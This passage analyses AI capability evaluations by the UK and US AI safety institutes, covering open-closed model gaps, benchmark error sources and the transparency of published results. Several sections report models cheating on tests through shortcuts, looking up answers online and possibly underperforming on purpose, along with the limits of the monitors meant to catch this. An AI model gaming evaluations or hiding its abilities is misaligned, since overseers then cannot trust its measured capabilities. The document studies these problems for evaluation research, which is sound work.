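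AISI also warned that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's own estimates of the lag had already varied. In June, senior AISI official Andrew Strait said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

### Is the gap growing?

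Estimates from outside government also range from a few months to most of a year. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using a form of item response theory. Open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate.

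*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, compared the lag between open and closed models on public and private benchmarks. It used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

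This method can give a longer lag than matching whole models. For example, Kimi K2.5 passed one threshold ten months after a closed model had. No earlier open model had passed it, so the team counted the full ten months, even though Kimi K2.5 as a whole was less than ten months behind. The lags measured on private benchmarks may also be too long. Some testers ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower scores, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics benchmarks.

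AISI's finding of a narrower gap doesn't necessarily contradict this. AISI measured only cyber abilities and compared mid-2026 with most of 2025, whereas the WeirdML team measured many abilities, starting from the low point in January 2025. Epoch's change from three months to four is small for a measure that depends on a few model releases. Together, the estimates are good evidence that open models were several months behind in the first half of 2026, but they conflict on whether the gap was growing.

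The gaps between model releases add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150.0 and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The lag is more than eight months if measured from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, and five months if measured from that of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet caught. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it is unclear from Epoch's data which of the two is the closer match. Some of the error probably moves all the scores together, in which case the ranking is more reliable than the interval suggests.

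### Open and closed, Chinese and American

AISI compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2025 and early 2026, both comparisons usually depended on the same few models, because the strongest open models came from China and the strongest closed models from the United States. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models, the results from July 2024 onward were almost the same. Before then, the Chinese models were notably further behind than open models in general, because the strongest open models were Meta's Llama models, which are American.

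The open–closed lag and the Chinese–American lag can diverge again. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models, and Alibaba sells access to some Qwen models without publishing their weights. A strong open model from an American company would shorten the open–closed lag and leave the Chinese–American lag unchanged. If a Chinese company stopped publishing the weights of its best model, open models could fall further behind even if China didn't. In October 2026 the newsletter Interconnects covered Meta's latest work under the line "US open weights are back!", so Chinese models may no longer be a good stand-in for open ones.

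The open–closed lag is more useful to someone defending a computer network, because it suggests how soon an attacker might have a similar model without effective safeguards, while the Chinese–American lag is more useful for judging competition between the two countries' AI industries.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 was much longer than DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found that V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical report put the model three to six months behind the best closed models, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger.

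Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three tests explain most of V4's low score, and found something to question in each:

- **CTF-Archive-Diamond**, the cyber benchmark. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and used IRT to estimate the rest.
- **PortBench**, which asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI built it and keeps it private.
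- **ARC-AGI-2**, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI's scoring differs from that of the public leaderboard.

CAISI's published scores support the point about the three tests. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on each of them but by at most seven points on the other six, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of those six. The weighting increased the effect. Among the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 the only abstract reasoning test, so each had a fifth of the weight. PortBench had a tenth, which was half of the software domain's share. If V4's score came from these nine benchmarks alone, the three disputed tests had half of the total weight.

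This doesn't make the result wrong. Both models got 96% on one of the mathematics benchmarks, and a test on which both score that high can't show much about which is better. In an IRT model, a task with a 50% chance of success gives about six and a half times as much information about ability as a task with a 96% chance. Harder tests should have more influence on the estimate, provided they measure something people care about.

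CAISI had addressed the suspicion of cherry-picking in the evaluation itself. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have dropped tests on which V4 did well. It also used two non-public sets of questions, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, which made it less likely that a model had trained on the answers. These are good answers to the charge of cherry-picking, but they don't show that the benchmarks were balanced to begin with. Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench to judge whether its tasks are fair.

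The objection to the ARC-AGI-2 scoring is weaker than it first appears, because CAISI scored the American models the same way, which lowered their results too. A comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives official scores of 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Opus 4.6, compared with CAISI's 79% and 63%. The objection to the cyber score is stronger, since a partial test adds uncertainty to a domain that had no other current benchmark.

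Brand and Lambert also criticised CAISI's simple scaffold, because developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. CAISI used one standard agent and fixed token budgets to make the results comparable. A better setup would probably raise both sides' scores, and Brand and Lambert don't show that V4 would gain more than GPT-5.5. They point instead to Epoch's index, where the lag had stayed between three and seven months since R1, although they think its setups are also too simple. They also disagree with each other. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in real use, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

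The WeirdML team's comparison is some of the best outside support for CAISI, because it found a lag nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. One would expect this difference if developers of open models trained them towards well-known tests, deliberately or not. The support is only partly independent, since the team's private benchmarks include ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI also used. AISI's results for V4 are mixed, with a lag of five months on short cyber tasks and more than seven on long attacks.

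Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate for V4 on difficult, unfamiliar tasks. It is too long for exam questions in science and mathematics, where V4 was close to the best American models. A range of about five to eight months would describe the evidence better than CAISI's single figure.

### What one ability score can hide

A single score assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A model that solves 90% of cyber tasks and 50% of mathematics problems could get the same score as one with the opposite results, although a network defender would worry much more about the first. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects that treating the gap as one distance conceals models' particular abilities. Researchers can check how serious the problem is by testing whether several abilities would explain the models' answers better than one. *Item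 Response Theory for AI Safety* did this kind of analysis on 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

CAISI's separate cyber scale partly solves the problem, but even a cyber score combines very different achievements. In ExploitBench, a model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing a program to *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

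The set of tests can also change between assessments. CAISI estimated the overall lag at eight months for V4 in May and six for GLM-5.2 in July, but between the two it dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks with published scores for both models, the two were nearly level. GLM-5.2's biggest lead was seven points, on the cyber test for which V4's score was partly an estimate, and it was two points behind on PortBench. Yet CAISI considered GPT-5 the most similar American model to V4, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, the most similar to GLM-5.2. Some of that difference probably comes from the new set of tests, so the two lags are poor evidence that China was catching up.

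Ability scores also leave out price. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI found a much larger difference when it compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which had a similar score on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

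## Why the curves can run too low or too high

An error that affects every model equally moves the whole curve up or down but leaves its growth rate roughly the same. If an error affects newer and older models differently, it also changes the growth rate. The institutes' results contain both kinds of error, and testers have measured the size of several.

### Why scores can be too low

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. For the Trends Report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. It changed the tool that runs commands, rewrote the model's instructions and reorganised the agent to cope with longer tasks. The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as a non-optimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

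The best score on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose by about 30 points between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, roughly three points a month. If the scaffold's gain carried over to those tasks, two weeks of engineering raised scores about as much as three months of progress in the models. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the report's text gives it for the "development set", which usually means the tasks used for tuning. However, a chart caption suggests that AISI tuned the scaffold on separate tasks.

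Basic scaffolds can also distort the slope. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering tasks, AISI compared the best model in a basic scaffold with the best agent built by outside developers. The outside scaffolds' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then shrank. If basic scaffolds held older models back more than newer ones, a curve based on them starts too low and rises too steeply. AISI couldn't tell whether the advantage shrank because scaffolds had become less important, because scores were nearing the benchmark's limit, or because scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the newest models.

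#### Computing budgets

The Trends Report acknowledges that AISI did not give models as much computing power as they could use. AISI's March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate.

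A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. The relationship is loose, however, since Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest self-contained tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

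When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The choice of budget can therefore change a model's horizon sixfold, which is about a year's growth on the trend line if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

Outside cyber, the effect varies much more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow:

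| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

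The gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large, but on HealthBench even a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. We can't infer from this how a larger budget would affect scores on AISI's chemistry and biology exams, because Humanity's Last Exam also consists of questions answered without tools, and models gained a lot there.

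An institute can afford larger token budgets when it tests a single model. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average cost was around $10 per attempt. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five attempts at each of 107 tasks, which would cost about $5,000 at that price. The total rises if the institute also retests older models. The same paper found that cheap runs, cut off at one million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models but predicted poorly which new tasks a model would be able to solve.

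AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to find the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. CAISI sets fixed limits of 500,000 or one million "weighted" tokens on several of its agent tests. Each token that a model rereads counts as only 2% of a token, so these limits can't be compared directly with AISI's. CAISI notes that its scores on one public software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget.

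#### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model may refuse a task because of its training even when the developer's filters are off, as they were in AISI's cyber tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI overcame the refusals by retrying a few times. Neither institute has quantified how many points models lose through refusals, or how much fine-tuning would add to cyber and biology scores.

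A model might also hide its ability on purpose. AISI found no sign of this in past test records, but its detection methods have limits. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity worked well on small models, but both they and the monitors that read a model's written output were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. Monitors can mistake unintentional errors, which are more common on hard tasks, for deliberate ones.

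### Why scores can be too high

Test questions or their answers can leak into a model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data without having the skill the question was meant to test. Both institutes keep some tests private for this reason.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice between public and private tests can matter. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75%, only four points below the older Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, an 18-point gap. Leaked answers could produce this pattern, but so could legitimate training on problems that resemble the public test. PortBench also tests a different kind of task, so the 14-point increase in the gap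 can't be attributed to contamination alone.

An agent with internet access can find answers during the test as well. NIST cites work by the testing company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. AISI gives its cyber agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, but this means the agents can also look up answers.

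#### Grading errors

Graders can be too lenient or too strict. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers but makes no other mistakes, a model that should score 20% gets 24%, and one that should score 80% gets 81%. This raises weaker models' scores more, so the curve is too high and slightly too flat. If a grader instead rejects 5% of correct answers, the weaker model loses one point and the stronger one loses four, which also flattens the curve.

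AISI has published a statistical method for checking how reliable its language-model graders are, but the Trends Report gives no error rate for the graders behind its charts. Tests scored by ordinary software can also be flawed. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports that it changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy loopholes.

Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and gave credit for the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the test told models whether each answer was correct, and nine when it didn't. Users couldn't give a model this feedback on a question with no known answer. It is more realistic in cyber tests, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

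#### Shortcuts

Models sometimes reach the required result in a way the test did not intend. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the center's past test records for such successes and found them in roughly 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks and 4.8% of runs on an internal cyber benchmark. These figures are minimums. Removing the shortcuts would barely change the public benchmark results, but the almost five points on the cyber benchmark are enough to reorder models with similar scores.

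AISI counted all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. According to Constantin, the rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates don't show that AISI's published scores are inflated by this much. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* states that people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, as far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected them.

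This is reassuring, but some cases are hard to catch. Models were unreliable when asked about shortcuts and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. AISI doesn't specify whether its reviewers read every transcript or only a sample. CAISI judged that reading all of its own would be infeasible. It has several language models look for suspicious cases and combines their verdicts, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes.

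The largest measured effect comes from outside government. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different 50% time horizons, depending on how it treated runs with shortcuts:

- counted as failures, 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
- left out, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours);
- counted as successes, more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The strictest rule, which treats every shortcut as a failure, can make the score too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly.

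Shortcuts would also make a curve too steep if newer models used them more and testers missed them. In an experiment cited by NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI, however, found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, though it compared only five models.

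#### Tasks simpler than real work

A model's score may overstate what it can do at work even when it doesn't cheat. METR keeps its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and models, but most real work depends on earlier conversations or unwritten knowledge. The institutes disclose their own simplifications, such as the lack of defenders in AISI's simulated networks, but they have no agreed way to use a score on a simplified task to estimate how well a model would do the real job.

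### Errors that could go either way

Replacing or removing tasks can move a curve up or down. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimated doubling time became shorter, although most individual models' horizons stayed within the old margins of error. The horizon of the top model, Opus 4.5, rose from four hours and 49 minutes to five hours and 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. METR recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

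AISI limits this problem by using the same 70 tasks to compare cyber models across the years. It also checked its comparison of open and closed models using all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models most closely. This is good evidence that a comparison between models can stay the same when the budget and tasks change, even if the scores don't. The tighter internet controls AISI introduced after its August incident could still make earlier and later results less comparable if the earlier agents benefited from freer access.

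When models solve nearly every task in a test, a curve of their scores flattens, but their estimated time horizon can rise almost without limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In May 2026, AISI wrote that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons.

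Missing a model can only lower a line that tracks the best result so far, but the effect on the slope depends on the model's date. If testers miss a strong early model, the curve starts too low and looks too steep, while missing a recent one makes it look too flat. For example, around the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder described Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the US government was blocking, as probably more capable than the models METR had measured.

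#### From test scores to real-world effects

The curves mostly measure what a model can do alone under test conditions. How much harm or good it does also depends on who can use it, what it costs and what happens when it fails. AISI's limitations section mentions delays, expense and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems. A customer using the public version, with its filters on, may get much less help with an attack than the testers did.

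A test can also understate a model's practical effect. Irregular, the company that partnered with AISI on the March 2026 study, proposes measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model with a 5% success rate costs $200 per success. An attacker who can fail repeatedly without getting caught may consider that cheap, although a chart would show the model failing 95% of the time. If one failed attempt alerts the target, the model is much less useful.

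People can also add skills that a model lacks. AISI's studies of novices measure this more directly than an exam does, but without published success rates, readers can't convert a rise in exam scores into a rise in successful experiments. This gap between the charts and the risks they are meant to track is the hardest one to correct with better statistics.

### Which claims hold up

An independent measurement of cyber ability gives some idea of the errors' combined effect. The firm Lyptus Research tested models using METR's method, with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The doubling time was 4.7 months on AISI's cyber tasks and 4.2 months on METR's software tasks. The three figures share a method but come from different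 sets of tasks.

All three agree that ability is rising quickly. AISI's simpler results also fit this conclusion, such as the rise from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. Better scaffolds and larger budgets might change the size of that rise, and undetected shortcuts might account for a few points of it. But none of the measured errors in those tests is large enough to explain the whole rise.

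The rough growth rate also holds up. Doubling times of 4.2 to 5.7 months mean that the length of tasks models can complete grows about fourfold to sevenfold a year. The length itself is less certain, since a larger budget multiplied one model's horizon by six and the treatment of shortcuts multiplied another's by more than 20. It is safer to say that the strongest models in mid-2026 can complete tasks that take hours than to give an exact number of hours.

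The evidence for exact rates and dates is much weaker. Suppose a model has a three-hour horizon. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, would take about 16 months at a doubling time of 4.2 months and about 21 months at 5.7. If a small budget had made the measured starting horizon six times too low, models would reach 40 hours 11 to 15 months sooner.

The dates of past milestones are also uncertain. Models may have been able to complete half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks before AISI recorded it, because weak elicitation and small budgets probably lowered scores in those tests more than undetected shortcuts raised them. The recorded date when models first beat the experts on AISI's biology questions could be too early if grading was lenient, or too late if elicitation was weak.

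## What the reports leave out and how often they appear

Outside researchers could settle some of these doubts by repeating the institutes' tests, but they would need to know which model got which score and what the tasks were. CAISI has published much of this. AISI leaves most of it out of the Trends Report but includes more in its blog posts.

### What an outsider can check

The Trends Report doesn't name the model or company behind any test score, and AISI keeps most of the tasks used for its capability charts private. AISI doesn't disclose the questions or the models behind its biology chart, for example, so readers can't repeat those tests to check the results.

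The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plots each anonymized model at its release date, so a reader with a list of product launches can sometimes guess which model a point represents, though a guess is a poor basis for checking a score. AISI also mentions OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples of the protections that several companies had added, but it doesn't say whose system took seven hours to break.

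Outsiders can check some parts of the report. AISI took its estimates of how far open models trail closed ones from Artificial Analysis and METR, and SWE-bench is a public benchmark. The persuasion research had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in the journal *Science*, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, a post by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025). AISI has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so anyone can run tests the way AISI does, but they have to supply their own tasks in place of the private ones.

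AISI's blog posts contain much more detail than the trend reports. The July 2026 post on open-weight models names every model in its main comparisons and gives the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the token limits. It also gives the cost of one full-length attempt at the simulated attack "The Last Ones": roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

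The cyber tasks are still private, but readers can compare results between institutes because the models are named. AISI and CAISI used different tests, and both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. Nobody outside the institutes can make that comparison for a point in the Trends Report, which doesn't name the model.

CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 disclose more. They name the models and give a score for each benchmark, which let Brand and Lambert trace V4's low overall score to three tests. Outsiders can also download either Chinese model and rerun the public benchmarks. The July 2026 scores for American models are harder to reproduce because ordinary customers can't get the unfiltered versions that CAISI tested. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, CAISI's private software test, on any model.

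CAISI doesn't always publish individual scores for American models. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI named the two Chinese models but described the leading American ones in the text only as a group. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If the group had two models, they could have succeeded on 20 tasks each, or on 35 and 5. The average shows that Kimi K3 was behind, but it doesn't show how dangerous the strongest American model was.

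The public knows least about the tests on unreleased models. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from across the US government take part in testing. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

### Reasons for withholding results

AISI says it keeps high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. This is a convincing reason to withhold the tasks themselves, since a detailed biology test could show someone which steps matter. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data.

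The risk of misuse is a weaker reason for hiding names. Telling attackers which company's safeguards fail in 10 minutes would help them choose a target, but only until the company fixes the weakness or withdraws the model. Security researchers who find similar flaws in ordinary software often tell the manufacturer first and publish later. In a September 2025 post, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards. AISI could also delay publishing names, for example until a year after the test.

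AISI says it doesn't name models because it wants to show high-level trends, not compare developers. A ranking could mislead readers, since AISI doesn't test every model under the same conditions. Companies might also start training their models to do well in a government ranking. But AISI's 2026 posts compare named models on cyber tests, and AISI gives each model the same token limit, which removes some of the difference in conditions. The same approach could work for at least some of the other tests.

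AISI may also want to protect its relations with companies, although it doesn't give this as a reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. AISI lost access in September 2026, when, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It regained access after 17 days.

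That interruption shows how easily AISI can lose access, which gives AISI a reason not to name the company with the weakest safeguards. The interruption came from American policy, though, so it isn't evidence that companies punish AISI for embarrassing results.

AISI has sometimes named companies. Four days after the Trends Report came out, Beaumont wrote that testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in their defences against biological misuse. The companies can accept this kind of disclosure, but without scores to compare, readers can't tell whose product is safer.

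### The case for publishing more

The UK government acknowledges in its press release on the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that protection "still varies across companies", but it doesn't share its evidence on which companies do better. That information would help customers such as hospitals and banks choose an AI system, and naming the companies would give the weaker ones a reason to improve.

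Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness because it hosts openly shared models and data, but the dispute over DeepSeek V4 supports the point. Critics could examine CAISI's weights and scores and identify specific weaknesses, which was more useful than a general suspicion that the result was wrong.

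Some results have to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors for classified tests, which would make the results more credible, but the public still wouldn't see them. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

The UK government says it published the Trends Report to strengthen transparency and build trust. Anonymous scores on private tasks only partly serve that aim, because readers must already trust AISI to believe them. Naming the models after a delay would improve transparency more than publishing dangerous test questions would, with much less risk.

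### Evaluations done and evaluations published

The institutes have done many more tests than they have described publicly. By 5 May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 completed CAISI evaluations. The main ones published by about then were three assessments of Chinese models and two joint reports with AISI from late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These five are at most an eighth of the total, but that fraction is rough because NIST doesn't define what it counts as one evaluation, and a single published assessment can cover several models.

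AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. In the titles and summaries of its blog posts up to then, it named only five that it had evaluated: the two from 2024 and, in a November 2025 post on alignment, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. More names appear in the full posts and in research papers. The Trends Report draws on all the models tested, but readers can't tell which ones AISI left out of any given chart.

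An institute with many unpublished results can choose what the public sees. If it picked results only because they were extreme, luck would exaggerate them slightly, as it does with a line tracking the best result so far. Choosing which developers to report on can have a far larger effect. In CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, the Chinese model complied with malicious requests far more often than the American models did, so an institute that published only the Chinese or only the American results would give a very different picture of AI safety.

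CAISI's published assessments since 2025 all focus on Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan directed. If CAISI had found a serious danger in an unreleased American model, it would probably not have told the public.

The Trends Report also leaves out results for some tasks. AISI published results for 11 of its 20 self-replication evaluations and for three of the nine flags in one simulated network. It may have had good reasons, such as the cost of running every task on every model. But the omissions could make models look stronger or weaker, depending on whether the missing tasks were harder or easier than the published ones.

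The Trends Report used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind. AISI's own 2025 cyber tests gave an estimate of six to ten months, but AISI didn't disclose it until July 2026, seven months after the report came out in December 2025. That estimate would have changed how readers understood the report, and network defenders would have wanted it at the time. The delay isn't evidence that AISI hid an inconvenient number, because the two estimates cover different abilities and AISI said in the report that it was still working on a more exact analysis.

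A public list of completed evaluations would make selective reporting easier to detect. Medicine has a similar system. Researchers register clinical trials before they know the results, so others can see which trials went unreported. An institute could list the date, subject and type of model for each evaluation without revealing the model's name or score. Readers would then know whether a published result came from one of three similar tests or one of 30.

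### What AISI has published and when

In its first year, AISI reported often, but mostly about the institute itself. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) came out in May, three and a half months after the third. It announced an office in San Francisco, a partnership with Canada and a team of more than 30 technical researchers. Only a short passage covers AISI's findings on models, which were that some had knowledge with harmful uses and that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. AISI published more detail the same day in its first technical post.

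The main publications on AISI's test results since then are:

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | First technical post, on publicly available models |
| 19 November 2024 | Pre-release evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the US institute |
| 18 December 2024 | Pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1, with the US institute |
| 26 November 2025 | Alignment tests of three Claude models |
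| 18 December 2025 | Trends Report, covering models released up to October 2025 |
| April–May 2026 | Cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| May 2026 | Cyber time horizons |
| July 2026 | Posts on token budgets, cheating, the open-weight gap and Kimi K3 |
| 28 September 2026 | Unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations |
| 26 October 2026 | Two posts on biological AI models and tools |
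| 2 December 2026 | Technical report on how well people can monitor AI systems |

AISI published no post devoted to the capabilities of a single named model for almost 16 months between its evaluations of o1 and Mythos Preview. The anonymous Trends Report appeared during that time. AISI has since become much more open about cyber results and has published them more often.

The December 2026 document, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), also reports trends: many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

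AISI promised "regular editions" of the Trends Report but never said how often they would appear, and the government's factsheet gives no interval either. AISI's research catalogue labels the report "(2025)", which would suit a yearly series but doesn't commit AISI to one. As of early December 2026 there was no second edition, and AISI's website was still promoting the first. If the series is yearly, the second edition would be due on 18 December.

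Publishing the reports on schedule has become harder. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) explains that evaluations are getting longer and more expensive, with some tests now needing hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster model releases leave less time to run them. It introduces a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the August incident and assigned several teams to improving security. It hasn't said whether any of this delayed a second edition.

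### How fast a figure ages

A time horizon becomes outdated at a rate that depends on how fast horizons are doubling. If the trend continues, an old figure is too low by this factor:

factor = 2^(age / doubling time)

With a doubling every eight months, a horizon measured a year ago is too low by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. With a doubling every four months, the factor is 2^(12/4), which is 8. The table also includes AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months:

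| Age of the figure | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 17 months | 4.4 | 12 | 19 |

The newest models in AISI's Trends Report were about two months old when the report came out. But its statement that models could complete cyber tasks of over an hour referred to mid-2025, about six months earlier. By early December 2026, that figure was about 17 months old, and anyone still using it would underestimate the length of cyber tasks models could complete by a factor of at least four, and probably more than ten.

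Percentages go out of date differently because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example with β = 1. If the horizon grows eightfold in a year, the success rate rises from 50% to 89% on one-hour tasks and from 20% to 67% on four-hour tasks. A reader who saw only the one-hour score might think progress had been modest.

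Estimates of the growth rate can also go out of date. AISI took about three months to publish its shorter doubling time for cyber. Until then, the published rate implied less than half as much growth over a year as AISI's newer estimate.

A short interruption in early access would hardly affect a long-term trend. AISI lost early access for 17 days in 2026, and if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by only about 9% in that time. The interruption could still have prevented AISI from testing an important model before release.

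### A yearly report or frequent posts

A yearly report is too slow to track time horizons. If results take two months to publish, they are 14 months old just before the next edition comes out. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the published figures are by then too low by a factor of about eight. Quarterly updates with the same delay would keep the error to a factor of about two.

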